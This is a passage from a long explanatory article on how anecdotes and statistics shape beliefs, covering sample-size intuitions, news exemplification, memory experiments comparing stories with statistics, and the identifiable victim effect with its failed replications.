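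When the news was mostly good, vivid wording made no difference to people who wanted the company to do well, but it led those who had bet against the company to forecast significantly higher growth. When the news was mostly bad, vivid wording lowered the forecasts only of those who wanted the company to succeed. Hales and colleagues explain that people accept welcome news without much scrutiny but examine unwelcome news closely, which makes them more sensitive to its wording. Vivid wording can therefore change a numerical estimate even when people have the figures and a financial reason to be accurate, though in these experiments it did so only when the news was unwelcome.

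### What vividness adds to a single case

A reasonable guess is that vivid wording shifts attitudes by about 0.2 standard deviations on average when the anecdote is true and its facts are held constant. This is close to Blondé and Girandola's figure without outliers, but it may be too high because there are signs of publication bias and some experiments changed more than the wording.

The effect of vivid wording on beliefs about frequency is even less certain, because Blondé and Girandola pooled results only for attitudes and intentions, which can change while people's estimates stay the same. So there is little basis for blaming a false statistical belief on colourful wording alone.

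Wording could still matter by determining which cases people read about. An experiment in which everyone reads the same report can't detect this, because people read a pallid report in full in the laboratory even if they wouldn't have finished it at home. Frey and Eagly tried to get closer to ordinary life by presenting messages in passing, and the vivid version was less persuasive. But their participants still had only one message to hear, rather than a page of headlines to choose from.

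## Generalizing from a handful of cases

Someone who has read reports on three patients who took a drug has a sample of three. Even if nobody chose those patients for their outcomes, the three can easily misrepresent thousands of others, because small samples tend to differ more from the whole population than large ones do. Psychologists disagree about how well people understand this, partly because the answer depends on how they ask.

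### The two hospitals

In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Tversky and Kahneman describe a town with two hospitals. The larger delivers about 45 babies a day and the smaller about 15. About half of all babies are boys, but the exact share varies from day to day. For a year, each hospital records the days on which more than 60% of its babies are boys. They ask which hospital records more such days.

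The smaller hospital has more days on which over 60% of the babies born are boys. With 15 births a day, that means at least 10 boys, since 9 would be exactly 60%. If boys and girls are equally likely, 15 births can turn out in 2¹⁵ = 32,768 equally likely ways, and 4,944 of these include 10 or more boys. That is 15.1%, or about 55 days a year. At the larger hospital, the probability of at least 28 boys out of 45 is about 6.8%, or 25 days a year.

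The typical distance between a day's share of boys and 50% (the standard deviation) is 50 percentage points divided by the square root of the number of births. This gives 12.9 points for 15 births and 7.5 for 45, so it takes four times as many cases to halve the error. Very small samples vary widely. A clinic with three births a day would have more than 60% boys on half of all days, and only boys on about 46 days a year. The hospital with 15 births a day would have an all-boy day about once in 90 years.

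Only 21 of the 95 students who answered chose the smaller hospital. Another 21 chose the larger, and 53 thought the numbers would be about the same. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people judge how likely a sample is by how closely it resembles the population, a shortcut they called the representativeness heuristic. A day with 60% boys resembles the expected 50% equally well in either hospital, so people ignore the number of births. People made the same mistake about height when they judged a sample of 1,000 men as likely as a sample of 10 to average more than six feet.

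Training in research didn't seem to prevent such errors. In *Belief in the law of small numbers* (1982, first published in 1971), Tversky and Kahneman asked people at two professional meetings of psychologists to suppose that an experiment on 20 people had produced a statistically significant result, with a test score of z = 2.23. They then asked how likely a separate group of 10 people was to produce a significant result too, using a one-tailed test (which looks for an effect only in the expected direction). The median answer was 85%.

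The right answer is a little under half. Even if the first experiment measured the true effect exactly, halving the sample reduces the expected z-score to 2.23 / √2 ≈ 1.58, below the 1.645 needed for significance. The psychologists apparently expected 10 people to reflect the population almost as closely as a much larger group would. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that this belief leads researchers to choose samples that are too small and to trust the results too much.

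People misjudge random samples even when they are paid to be accurate. In two experiments with such payments, Benjamin, Moore and Rabin found that participants overestimated how often a short series of coin flips would be balanced between heads and tails, and underestimated how often a large sample would come out close to half heads. People seem to expect small and large samples to behave more alike than they do.

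Generalizing from a few cases doesn't always make people overconfident. Tversky and Kahneman describe an urn in which two thirds of the balls are one color, either red or white, and one third are the other. One person draws 4 red balls and 1 white, and another draws 12 red and 8 white. Each red ball doubles the odds that the urn is mostly red, and each white ball halves them. The first person's odds are therefore 2³, or 8 to 1, and the second person's are 2⁴, or 16 to 1. Most people wrongly think the first sample is much stronger evidence, because 80% red is more striking than 60%. But the odds they give in such problems are far less extreme than the correct ones.

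### Tasks in which people do use sample size

*Intuitions About Sample Size* (Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer, 1997) argues that the hospital problem makes people look worse at reasoning about sample size than they are. Most people know that a larger sample generally gives a better estimate. But the hospital problem requires them to judge how hundreds of daily percentages will spread out over a year, and the answer doesn't follow directly from this rule.

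In another problem, young men register for the draft at two post offices, 25 a day at one and 100 a day at the other, and a clerk at each records their average height. People can use the familiar rule that larger samples tend to be more accurate to work out which office's average was probably closer to the national average on a particular day. They find it much harder to say which office will have more days in a year with an average of at least six feet.

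Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer collected 35 results from multiple-choice problems of these two kinds. In the six groups that judged a single sample from each source, between 56% and 87% of people answered correctly, with a median of 76%. In the 29 groups that judged many repeated samples, between 7% and 59% answered correctly, with a median of 33%, the rate expected from guessing at random among three answers.

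Six groups isn't many, but Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer also reviewed 35 studies that used other measures, such as people's confidence in an estimate. Participants largely ignored sample size in only four of them, and the median effect of sample size was a correlation of 0.43. So people do have some feeling for sample size.

People also allow for how much a group varies. In an experiment that Nisbett and colleagues published in 1983, participants used samples of different sizes to estimate how common a property was in an invented population. Sample size affected estimates of obesity among an island people (a correlation of 0.52) more than estimates of the color of a kind of bird (0.23). It mattered least for properties that people expect to be uniform. This is sensible, because one piece of a metal is enough to show that the metal conducts electricity, but one overweight islander is poor evidence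 about the others.

Anecdotes would do little harm if people always reasoned like this, but Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer compared only samples drawn at random from the same population. They left out problems that set a few personal experiences against a large sample presented as statistics. Someone who reads a story next to a rate has to make that comparison, and may do it badly despite knowing that more cases are better.

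### A few people against the average

In 1977, Eugene Borgida and Richard Nisbett compared how average ratings and personal comments influenced students who were choosing courses. Some saw average ratings from students who had already taken the courses, while others heard brief comments in person from a few of those students. The comments influenced their choices far more than the ratings did.

The comments, like Justin's account of the sushi, may have contained useful details that an average leaves out. The experiment was also about choices, so it is better evidence that a few people can outweigh many in a decision than that a few people can distort beliefs about what most students think.

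In 1980, Ruth Hamill, Timothy Wilson and Nisbett tested whether telling people how typical a case is changes how far they generalize from it. In the first of their two experiments, described in Changing Minds' *Biased sampling*, some people read a hardship story about a woman on welfare. The researchers told some readers that she was typical of people on welfare, told others that she was atypical, and told the rest neither. Readers came away with less favorable attitudes to welfare recipients in general than people who hadn't read the story, even when they had been told she was atypical. In the second experiment, people watched a filmed interview with a prison guard who was either humane or inhumane. Those who saw the humane guard thought better of prison guards in general than those who saw the inhumane one, again even when they had been told that the guard was atypical.

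The labels should have mattered a great deal. A case reliably described as typical is much better evidence than a random one because it sums up the whole group, so readers who trusted that label were right to change their minds about welfare recipients after reading about only one. But when a case is reliably described as atypical, readers have no reason to think the group is like that, since most guards must be kinder than one who is unusually cruel.

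However, Hamill and colleagues measured attitudes more than numerical estimates. Asking participants how many guards in a hundred treat prisoners badly would be a better test of statistical belief.

### The mix of people in a news report

Communication researchers call the individual cases in a report exemplars, and their influence on the audience's view of the whole issue exemplification. Dolf Zillmann and Hans-Bernd Brosius did much to develop the idea. In *Effects of Danger Exemplification on Risk Perception and Protective Behavior*, Zillmann (2020) assumes that dangerous incidents force people to pay attention and enter memory with little or no deliberate thought, and that incidents that arouse strong emotion also enter a long-term emotional memory. If he is right, a reader may later remember the cases but not the figures that came with them.

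*Effects of exemplification in news reports on the perception of social issues* describes an experiment that used a report about the minority of American family farmers who were in trouble. A selective version described only failing farms, a representative version described failing and successful farms in their true proportions, and a third version blended the two approaches. The general information in each version was either precise or imprecise. Readers of the selective version thought failure was more widespread than readers of the representative version did, and precise information did little to prevent this.

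An experiment with a magazine report on carjacking had a similar result. Readers considered carjacking a more serious national problem when the report used extreme cases than when it used more typical ones. Precise figures again made no difference, and the effect didn't fade over time.

These readers seem to have treated the people in the report as a small survey, although a journalist had chosen them. Another explanation is possible when the question is about public opinion. In *Do third-person perceptions amplify exemplification effects?*, 112 participants saw a website for rating professors on which a single user had commented on a university course. The comment could have a stronger effect on participants who believed that the media strongly influence other people. Such participants might expect others to read the comment and agree with it. That may be a poor prediction, but it is a different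 error from assuming that one student represents all of them. The result is tentative because each of the four experimental conditions had only about 28 people. This explanation also can't account for errors about farms, since reading about failing farms doesn't cause other farms to fail.

On television, the exemplars are often passers-by with an opinion. In *Effects of popular exemplars in television news*, Lefevere, De Swert and Walgrave conclude from earlier experiments that these interviews affect what viewers think about the issue as well as brightening up the story. A viewer can therefore pick up both an opinion and a false idea of how many people share it.

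Pooled results support exemplification, but not strongly. Across 26 comparisons with 5,480 people, messages with exemplars were more persuasive on average than messages with base rates or without exemplars. Persuasion isn't the same as a belief about frequency, but another meta-analysis separated different kinds of judgment and found that the effects seemed largest for estimates of frequency and public opinion, the judgments that would reveal a false statistical belief. These effects were less robust once the analysis accounted for many of the measurements not being independent, since ten answers from the same participants are weaker evidence than ten separate experiments.

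### Counting a statistic as one more case

In 2009, Natalie Obrecht, Gretchen Chapman and Rochel Gelman proposed an explanation for why a few cases can compete with a statistic about thousands. According to their encounter frequency theory, people count how often they come across information that something happens or doesn't happen. Each item counts as one, whether it is a story about one patient or a statistic about a thousand.

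Take the hospital records from the start of the report, in which a drug harmed 20 of 1,000 patients. A reader sees this 2% rate and then reads about some further patients, half of whom the drug harmed. The reader could combine the information in at least three ways:

| How the reader combines the information | 2 stories, 1 of harm | 20 stories, 10 of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Pool all the patients | 2.1% | 2.9% |
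| Average the 2% rate with the 50% share in the stories | 26% | 26% |
| Count the statistic and each story as one item | 33% | 48% |

The first row is correct if the new patients are a random sample. In the last row, the 2% statistic counts as a single report of no harm, so the reader has one report of harm among three items, or ten among 21. Obrecht and colleagues didn't specify how people turn their counts into a judgment, and a simple share is only the most obvious method. The percentages therefore illustrate the direction of the error but not its size.

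The readers in the last two rows both give stories far too much weight, but they respond differently to additional stories. If more stories arrive in the same proportion, a reader who averages the two shares doesn't change their estimate, while a reader who counts items moves further from the statistic with every batch, because the statistic still counts as only one item. Experimenters tested this with vaccine reports by changing the number of stories while keeping the mix the same, and the results fitted averaging better than counting.

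Encounter frequency theory also fits some statistics better than others. A reader might well treat a 2% rate as "it doesn't happen" and a 98% rate as "it happens". But a 40% risk of a serious side effect is a warning, and it would be odd to count it as a report of no harm just because it is below 50%.

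## Stories against statistics, at once and after a day

Someone who reads both a statistic and a story about the same restaurant may give the story too much weight immediately, or may weigh the two sensibly at first but forget the statistic overnight. Most experiments on stories and statistics measure people's views only once, right after reading, so they can detect only the immediate error.

### When both are fresh

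In 1997, Mike Allen and Raymond Preiss combined 15 studies and found that statistics were slightly more persuasive than stories, with an average correlation of about 0.10 (a d of about 0.2). In 2015, Simon Zebregs and colleagues found that statistics had more influence on beliefs and attitudes, while stories had more influence on intentions. Traci Freling and colleagues pooled results from 61 papers in 2020 and found that stories had more influence when people were emotionally engaged, for example by a severe threat to their own health, and statistics had more influence when they weren't.

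Oschatz and Marker (2020), in *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research*, combined 14 experiments, 12 of them about health. Right after the message, stories were more persuasive by d = 0.14. The advantage was 0.17 for attitudes and 0.16 for intentions, but only 0.02 for beliefs, with a 95% interval from −0.12 to 0.17.

These results conflict less than they seem to, partly because the studies compared stories with different kinds of messages. Oschatz and Marker compared stories with any message that argues from reasons and evidence, such as a brochure in a doctor's office. Such a brochure may contain no statistics, so a story could easily be more persuasive than the brochure but less persuasive than a good statistic.

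Soon after people encountered the messages, Zebregs and colleagues found that statistics changed beliefs more than stories did, while Oschatz and Marker found no clear difference. Neither result suggests that stories generally have the larger immediate effect on beliefs. Stories do change intentions more, but people can decide to get screened for cancer without changing their estimate of the risk.

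The topics also differ, and emotional engagement probably varies with them. A meta-analysis of a single subject, such as Choi, Chen and Guo (2025) on environmental messages, avoids some of this variation, but its result may not apply to medicine or crime.

None of these averages show whether people gave stories or statistics the right weight. For that, researchers need a task with a correct answer.

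### The product-review experiment

In the experiment with Justin's sushi review, Graeber and colleagues gave each participant a statistic about one hypothetical product, a story about another and no information about a third. Participants then estimated the probability of a positive review for each product. Every possible number of positive reviews was equally likely, so the best estimate before receiving any information was 50%.

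A day later, participants answered the same questions again without any new information. They knew from the start that what they read would affect their pay on both days. Graeber and colleagues excluded people who admitted to writing the information down, which left 985 participants.

One participant in ten had a chance to win $30, and more accurate estimates gave a better chance:

probability of winning (in percent) = 100 − (estimate − truth)² / 100,

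where the truth is 100 if a randomly selected review is positive and 0 if it is negative. This rule rewards honesty. Suppose a participant thinks a positive review is 70% likely. If they say so, they have a 91% chance of winning if the review is positive and 51% if it is negative, or 79% overall. If they claim to be certain of a positive review, their overall chance falls to 70%.

A statistic about many reviews need not call for a larger change than a single review. With a uniform starting belief and a large number of reviews, the best estimate after seeing a random sample is

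(positive reviews seen + 1) / (reviews seen + 2).

If 4 of 13 reviews are positive, this gives 5/15, or 33%. A single negative review gives 1/3, also 33%. The 13 reviews justify much more confidence in that figure, but both pieces of evidence should lower the estimate by about 17 points. Across all the statistics in the experiment, the correct change averaged 22.0 points. For the stories, it averaged 18.7 points if we count only whether the review was positive or negative.

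Participants came close to both figures on the first day, but not on the second:

| | Average change from 50% at once | Average change a day later | Share of the effect lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistic | 20.6 points | 5.6 points | 73% |
| Story | 18.3 points | 12.3 points | 32% |

The small lead for statistics on the first day is not very informative. As planned, Graeber and colleagues excluded people whose beliefs moved in the wrong direction after a statistic, which may have raised the average effect of statistics a little. The reversal is much larger and must come from memory, since participants learned nothing new in between.

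### Forgetting all of it or none of it

On the second day, participants also wrote down whatever they remembered about each product. For stories, 61% correctly recalled the type of information and whether it was positive or negative, compared with 27% for statistics. Nearly half mentioned details of the story without prompting, but just 7% could give the exact statistic. Only 1.5% mentioned their own estimate from the day before.

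The averages could mean that everyone remembered the statistic less well, or that most people had forgotten it completely while a few still remembered it. The second explanation fits the data well. If everyone who remembered kept their full change in belief and everyone else went back to 50%, the average effect on the second day would be 0.27 × 20.6 ≈ 5.6 points for statistics and 0.61 × 18.3 ≈ 11.2 points for stories. The actual figures were 5.6 and 12.3.

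Graeber and colleagues reached the same conclusion by directly comparing participants who recalled the information with those who did not. The beliefs of those who did not recall it returned almost to 50% on average. When participants did recall it, stories and statistics both lost little or none of their effect. The effect of a remembered statistic therefore lasts about as well as that of a remembered story, but few people remember the statistic.

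### Similarity and interference

To explain why, Graeber and colleagues adapted a model of memory by Pedro Bordalo and colleagues. People sometimes remember an exact figure. Otherwise, the question about a product acts as a cue, and memories that resemble the right one compete with it. This competition is called interference. The probability of retrieving the right memory is

1 / (1 + the summed similarity of all other memories to the right one),

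where a similarity of 0 means that two memories have nothing in common and 1 means that they are identical. A person who retrieves an irrelevant memory discards it and goes back to 50%.

A memory of rude waiters and collapsing sushi has little in common with a memory about a bicycle. A memory of a statistic has few features besides the product's name and the setting, so it is easier to confuse with other memories. Suppose there are two competing memories, each with a similarity of 0.1 to the story and 0.5 to the statistic. The person then retrieves the story with probability 1/1.2 = 83% and the statistic with probability 1/2 = 50%.

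If this is right, adding products should reduce recall of statistics more than recall of stories. Graeber and colleagues tested this with 1,018 people, who saw one, three or six products. The table compares the observed recall rates with those the model predicts from the invented similarities of 0.1 and 0.5.

| Products | Story, in the model | Statistic, in the model | Story, actual | Statistic, actual |
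|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 87% | 54% |
| 3 | 83% | 50% | 75% | 21% |
| 6 | 67% | 29% | 70% | 11% |

The model's figures are too high, partly because they leave out memories from outside the experiment, but the pattern is similar. People who saw six products instead of three had no more information to remember, because the extra products came with none, but their recall of the statistic still fell by about half.

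The model fits beliefs less well. The effect of a statistic shrank overnight by 6 points with one product, 14 with three and 19 with six, as expected. The effect of a story shrank by 5 points with one product, 9 with three and 5 with six, and the model doesn't explain why it shrank less with six products than with three. With only one product, the two effects shrank by nearly the same amount, so the difference between them seems to depend on having other things to remember.

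Stories also fade quickly when they are easy to confuse. In another experiment, everyone read three stories: a positive one about a bar and negative ones about a restaurant and a café. The next day, 47% of people recalled the bar story correctly if each story had dealt with a different aspect, such as food or service, but only 37% did if all three had been about interior design. The bar story's effect on beliefs fell from 18.7 points to 4.4 with distinct stories, and from 21.3 to 1.3 with similar ones. Even with distinct stories, it lost about three quarters of its effect, as much as statistics had lost in the main experiment.

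Giving the products similar names had a more striking effect, eliminating the advantage of stories over statistics after a day. Some participants had to remember information about a restaurant, a bicycle and a video game, and others about Restaurants A, B and C. Recall of the story about Restaurant A was 64% in the first group and 40% in the second. In the second group, about 3 points of the story's effect remained after a day, compared with about 4 points for a statistic.

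These results don't mean that readers soon forget the lesson of many similar news stories. In the experiments, mixing up two products could reverse a person's estimate because one had a positive review and the other a negative one. Someone who mixes up three burglary reports still remembers burglaries, and so may judge them to be common, as the availability heuristic would predict.

### Detail, emotion and the wording of the question

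Stories seem to be memorable more because of their details than because they describe a single case. In another experiment, some people learned only whether one randomly selected review was positive or negative, and 16% recalled this correctly a day later. Among others who were also asked to imagine what the review might look like, 42% recalled it. The same exercise raised recall of statistics from 22% to 36%, and the statistics' effect on beliefs faded by about 10.5 points instead of 14.7. The imagined details contained no evidence about the product, so they must have helped by making the information easier to remember.

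Emotion plays a smaller part. Graeber and colleagues varied whether a story's details matched the reviewer's verdict, were mixed or were neutral. Recall was 61% for matching details, 55% for mixed and 49% for neutral, so even stories with neutral details were remembered much better than statistics, at 27%.

It's less clear how much it helps recall if a story resembles the question people are later asked. In the 2022 version of the paper, 47% of people recalled a story that described a bar, and 40% recalled one about an unrelated experience there. This difference could be due to chance (p = 0.10), and the effect on beliefs pointed the other way. Graeber and colleagues concluded that this kind of similarity mattered little at best. In the version published in 2024, they instead conclude that similarity to the prompt drives the gap between stories and statistics, and that stories are easier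 to recall when they resemble the prompt more closely. They conclude in both versions that interference makes recall harder, so that part of the explanation is better supported.

### A statistic on Monday and a story on Tuesday

Suppose 100 people are judging a restaurant with a large number of reviews, and every share of positive reviews is equally likely beforehand. On Monday, they learn that 6 of 8 randomly selected reviews are positive. They also read Justin's story, a ninth randomly selected review, which is negative. If they count the story as one review, their best estimate of the share of positive reviews is (6 + 1) / (9 + 2), or 64%. They all then expect most reviews to be positive, so the statistic outweighs the story.

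By Tuesday, 27% of people still remember the statistic and 61% remember the story, as in the main experiment. If remembering one doesn't affect the chance of remembering the other, the 100 people divide as follows:

| What they remember on Tuesday | Number of people | Their estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 16 | 64% |
| Only the statistic | 11 | 70% |
| Only the story | 45 | 33% |
| Neither | 28 | 50% |

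The average estimate has fallen from 64% to 47%. The largest group now thinks two thirds of the reviews are negative, although everyone has reasoned correctly from what they remember. Asking these people to think harder about sample size wouldn't help, since most of them have forgotten there was a larger sample.

The example is simplified, because its story and statistic are about the same restaurant, while those in the experiment were about different products. When both are about one restaurant, remembering the story might remind people of the statistic or make it harder to recall. But the example shows how a fair-minded reader can end up with a distorted belief without overreacting to a story.

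### Delays of weeks and months

The experiments that Oschatz and Marker combined followed people for between 1 and 180 days, with an average of 62. The advantage of stories barely changed over that time, from 0.14 at once to 0.16 later. It should have grown if statistics generally faded much faster than stories. For beliefs, the advantage went from 0.02 to 0.11, but the later figure has a 95% interval from −0.11 to 0.34, so it is compatible with no difference or a fairly substantial one.

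This is consistent with the product-review experiment. The competing messages were often full of explanations and examples, so they may have been much easier to remember than "4 of 13". Many participants also had just one message on the subject to remember, and Graeber and colleagues found almost no gap in how quickly beliefs faded when there was only one product.

The advantage of stories may also shrink over longer periods. Oschatz and Marker found that it fell by 0.002 a day. They described this as close to zero, but it amounts to about 0.06 a month. A line with that slope through the average would put the advantage at about 0.28 after one day and slightly below zero after six months. With only 14 studies and a p-value of 0.037, the result is weak evidence of a decline, but it also gives little support to the view that the advantage is permanent.

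The 73% and 32% figures are good evidence about what happens in one day to short pieces of information about several products, but much weaker evidence about what a newspaper reader will believe in a year. Longer studies with actual statistics would settle that question better.

### What remains after a correction

Stories can also distort beliefs before people have had time to forget anything, so forgetting can't be the whole explanation. In the company experiments by Musolff and colleagues, participants who knew that a verdict was about a different company still shifted their beliefs about 3 points further when it came with a story. The stories were false only in that they were about another company.

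Stories and bare verdicts differed by 4.4 points in a follow-up experiment, even when participants had to confirm that they had read the correction before giving their estimate. In another experiment, participants knew that the information was irrelevant before they saw it, and the difference was still 3.1 points.

Musolff and colleagues propose that a story makes people imagine a company like the one it describes, which shifts their view of the company for better or worse. They suggest that people can't fully reverse this shift after the correction. To look for signs of this, the researchers asked 1,000 people to speak for at least 20 seconds about their impression of each company, and used software to rate how positive their voices sounded. The difference in tone after positive and negative information was about twice as large for irrelevant stories as for irrelevant bare verdicts. Participants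 also said they could imagine the company more vividly after a story (3.7 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale).

If people are imagining a good or bad company, a neutral description should have less effect. Musolff and colleagues replaced the praise or criticism with plain facts, such as the company's industry and office locations. The difference between stories and bare verdicts fell from 2.4 points for the original written stories to 0.9 and was no longer statistically significant. But the 95% interval runs from −0.7 to 2.4, so its upper end equals the original effect. The drop could be due to chance, and this experiment doesn't firmly establish that praise and criticism cause the problem.

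Many participants knew that the story had influenced them. Musolff and colleagues asked 2,000 people whether they had used the irrelevant story, and the effect was concentrated among those who said yes. Those who said no still shifted their estimates by about 1 point after a story, but this wasn't clearly more than after a bare verdict (p = 0.096), so the evidence that stories influence people without their awareness is weak. People were also slightly more confident after an irrelevant story than after an irrelevant bare verdict (41.6 versus 37.6 out of 100), even though their estimates were less accurate.

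ECONtribute's *Why we prefer stories to statistics* (2026) summarizes the finding by saying that false statistics had little effect. But the "statistic" in these experiments was one analyst's verdict, which is a bare anecdote. The experiments show that adding a story to a single case makes the case's influence harder to undo, but not how people respond when they learn that a rate based on thousands of cases was wrong.

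The experiments also measured beliefs within minutes of the correction. A correction such as "this was about another company" has few details, so it may be as hard to remember as a statistic. If people forget it sooner than the story, the story's remaining effect could grow over the next day, but Musolff and colleagues did not test this.

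## The identifiable victim effect and its failed replications

In 1968, the economist Thomas Schelling contrasted an individual life with a statistical one. He wrote that if a six-year-old girl with brown hair needs thousands of dollars for an operation that will keep her alive until Christmas, many people will mail in small change to save her. But if Massachusetts hospitals will get worse without a sales tax, and slightly more patients will die, hardly anyone will cry or write a check.

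The identifiable victim effect is the reported tendency to give more help to a specific person than to unidentified or statistical victims. A famous example is Jessica McClure, an 18-month-old who spent 58 hours trapped in a Texas well in 1987 and whose family received more than $700,000 from strangers. People tell this story because so much money came in, so it is poor evidence of how much a typical identified child receives. The early experiments found the effect, but most of the larger ones that followed did not.

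### What sets the girl apart

Schelling's girl differs from the hospital patients in at least four ways, which researchers have often tested together:

- She is determined, because it is already settled who will die without help. A victim can be determined even if donors know nothing about them.
- She is described. Donors know her age and hair color, and a charity could add her name and photograph.
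- She is single. A charity could also name and photograph eight children.
- She is a large share of her group. Saving her saves everyone in immediate danger, whereas saving ten hospital patients may help only a tiny fraction of those at risk.

Jenni and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"*, tried to separate several possible causes of the effect by asking people how important it was to prevent various deaths. Two of the scenarios described safety programs that would each save 25 lives a year, one out of 50,000 lost on the nation's roads and the other out of 25 lost at a single highway interchange. Of the 86 people who rated both programs, 44 rated the interchange program higher and 13 rated it lower. When another group compared the programs side by side, most of those with a preference also favored the interchange program.

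Describing the victim made no such difference. Eight people thought it more important to rescue a young secretary on her way to see her parents than an anonymous accident victim, while 13 thought it less important and 64 saw no difference. The people at the interchange were just as anonymous as those on other roads, so some of the concern for identifiable victims may be concern about proportions. But the participants were rating importance, and donors might respond differently.

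### Victims chosen but not described

Any description of a victim, even a name, may give people an extra reason to help. *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim* (Small and Loewenstein, 2003) therefore varied only whether the victim had already been selected.

In Small and Loewenstein's laboratory game, students received $10 each, and half of them lost it by drawing the wrong card. Those who kept their money could share it with one of the losers. Some drew the loser's number before deciding how much to give, and others drew it afterward. Nobody learned whose number it was. The average gift was $3.42 when the student had already drawn the number and $2.12 when they had not (p = 0.02). However, Small and Loewenstein assigned whole groups of students to one version or the other, but their test treated each student as independent, so the evidence may be weaker than the p-value suggests.

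They then paid 234 people around Pittsburgh $5 each for a survey and gave them a letter from Habitat for Humanity, a charity that builds homes. The letter described four families and said either that the charity had already chosen one of them or that it would choose one. People gave $2.93 on average if it had already chosen and $2.33 if it had not. The difference (d of about 0.26) was only just significant (p = 0.05).

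### One sick child or eight

Kogut and Ritov (2005), in *The "Identified Victim" Effect*, varied both how the victims were described and how many there were. They asked 247 students in Jerusalem how much they would give to save either one sick child or eight. The treatment would cost 1.5 million shekels (about $300,000) in both cases. The table shows the average hypothetical donation in shekels.

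| What students knew about the victims | One child | Eight children |
|---|---|---|
| No personal details | 47 | 44 |
| Age | 26 | 47 |
| Age and name | 73 | 45 |
| Age, name and picture | 84 | 43 |

The full description nearly doubled donations to one child but made no difference for eight. The fully described child also received about twice as much as the eight fully described children combined, though saving all eight required the same sum as saving the one. But each group had only about 31 students, and their answers varied greatly. Knowing only the child's age seemed to cut donations almost in half, but that difference was probably due to chance.

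Kogut and Ritov suggest that people more readily take the perspective of a single child who is described to them, and feel distress as a result. In a second experiment, 112 students reported the most distress about the described child, averaging 5.3 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.0 for one child without a description.

They also ran an experiment with real money, in which 78 students gave an average of 6.37 shekels to one described child or 3.22 to eight. Real donations are better evidence than hypothetical pledges, but every child had a name and a picture, so the experiment tests whether people prefer one victim to many, not whether they prefer a described victim to an anonymous one.

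Compassion fade is the decline in help as the number of victims grows. *Helping one or helping many?*, a meta-analysis of 41 studies with 13,259 people, found that larger groups of victims tend to receive less help. Even if that finding holds up, it doesn't show that names and photographs increase giving.

### Rokia and the lesson about giving

Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) ran the best-known experiments, reported in *Sympathy and callousness*. They paid people on a university campus five one-dollar bills to complete a survey, then handed them a letter asking for a donation to Save the Children. One version of the letter had a photograph and short description of Rokia, a desperately poor seven-year-old in Mali. The other gave statistics about hunger in Africa, such as the more than three million children affected by food shortages in Malawi.

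Half of the 121 participants in the first experiment read a short lesson before the letter. The lesson explained that people usually react more strongly to specific people than to statistics, and contrasted the donations for Jessica McClure with the muted reaction to thousands of children dying in car accidents.

| Content of the letter | Average gift without the lesson | Average gift after the lesson |
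|---|---|---|
| Statistics | $1.17 | $1.26 |
| Rokia | $2.83 | $1.36 |

Small and colleagues accept that there is no correct amount to give, so the bias they claim to have found is an inconsistency. On these figures, the lesson nearly eliminated that inconsistency, but only because people gave Rokia about half as much.

Participants might have taken the lesson as a hint that people give too much to individuals. Small and colleagues therefore gave another 99 people one of two versions of the lesson, which emphasized either the stronger reaction to individuals or the weaker reaction to statistics. The wording made no significant difference, and average gifts were between $1.00 and $1.43 in all four groups. This makes it less likely that participants were responding to the wording, but they may still have guessed what the researchers were interested in.

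In a third experiment, 159 people read Rokia's story, the statistics or both. They gave $2.38 after the story alone, $1.14 after the statistics alone and $1.43 after both. If the statistics had only added a reason to give, people who read both should have given the most. Small and colleagues think statistics make people calculate, which dampens their sympathy. Another possibility is that the statistics made a few dollars seem too little to matter.

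To separate these explanations, the researchers had another group of people either do arithmetic or describe their feelings before reading a letter. People gave Rokia significantly less after the arithmetic. Since the arithmetic can't have changed how large the problem seemed, this supports the idea that calculation matters. But in the experiment with the lesson, people who read about Rokia did not report significantly stronger feelings than people who read the statistics, which counts against an explanation based on sympathy.

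The letters also differed in too many ways for the comparison to establish that people gave more because Rokia was identifiable. Hart, Lane and Chinn (2018) point out in *The elusive power of the individual victim* that only Rokia's letter had a photograph, told a story and explained how a donation would help. Her letter was also entirely about a child, while the statistics included adults.

### An average close to zero

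In a 2016 meta-analysis of 41 effects, Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley found an average correlation of 0.05, equivalent to a d of about 0.1. The identifiable victim effect seemed reliable mainly under narrow conditions, such as when an appeal for money showed a photograph of a poor child who bore little responsibility for the problem. The three studies best able to detect a small effect found almost nothing, including one with 12,802 participants and a correlation of 0.004.

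Maier, Wong and Feldman later reanalyzed these results and found moderate evidence of publication bias. They estimated the average correlation at 0.002, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.004, and the data favored no effect over an effect by about 15 to 1. The study of 12,802 people would by itself leave a margin of error of about 0.017 in either direction. The interval is much narrower than that because the method averages over models with and without an effect, and here gives most weight to those without one.

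An average near zero doesn't rule out an effect for children like Rokia, but Maier and colleagues also repeated the Rokia experiments and found no effect there. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, gives a partial eta squared of .000, with a 95% interval from .000 to .003. The original figure for the difference between Rokia and the statistics was .06. Even the top of the new interval corresponds to a d of only about 0.11.

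This also weakens the finding that telling donors about the effect makes them less generous. There is now little reason to expect this, because there is no gap in giving for the lesson to close.

### Large experiments with closer comparisons

Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*, repeated the second of Kogut and Ritov's experiments with 2,003 Americans and analyzed responses from 1,835 of them. Participants imagined that they had just earned $5 and chose how much to give to one sick child or eight. Neither describing the children nor changing their number significantly affected donations, and the two factors didn't interact as they had in the original experiment in Jerusalem. The same was true of distress.

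People did not give more to save eight children than to save one. This is still odd if they care about the number of lives saved, but it shows insensitivity to number rather than a preference for the individual.

Hart and colleagues used a stricter comparison than the original Rokia experiments. They gave 1,085 Americans nearly identical text about either Rokia or girls across Kenya, with a photograph of a child, a map or no image. Neither the text nor the image significantly affected feelings, donations, willingness to volunteer or support for government aid. An earlier experiment with 924 people also found no significant differences between appeals that presented one poor mother, five mothers, statistics about millions, or statistics with one mother added.

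Each of these experiments could probably have detected a correlation of about 0.11, according to Hart and colleagues, but could easily have missed one of 0.05. They are therefore good evidence against a large effect but not against a very small one.

### Whether the replications were fair

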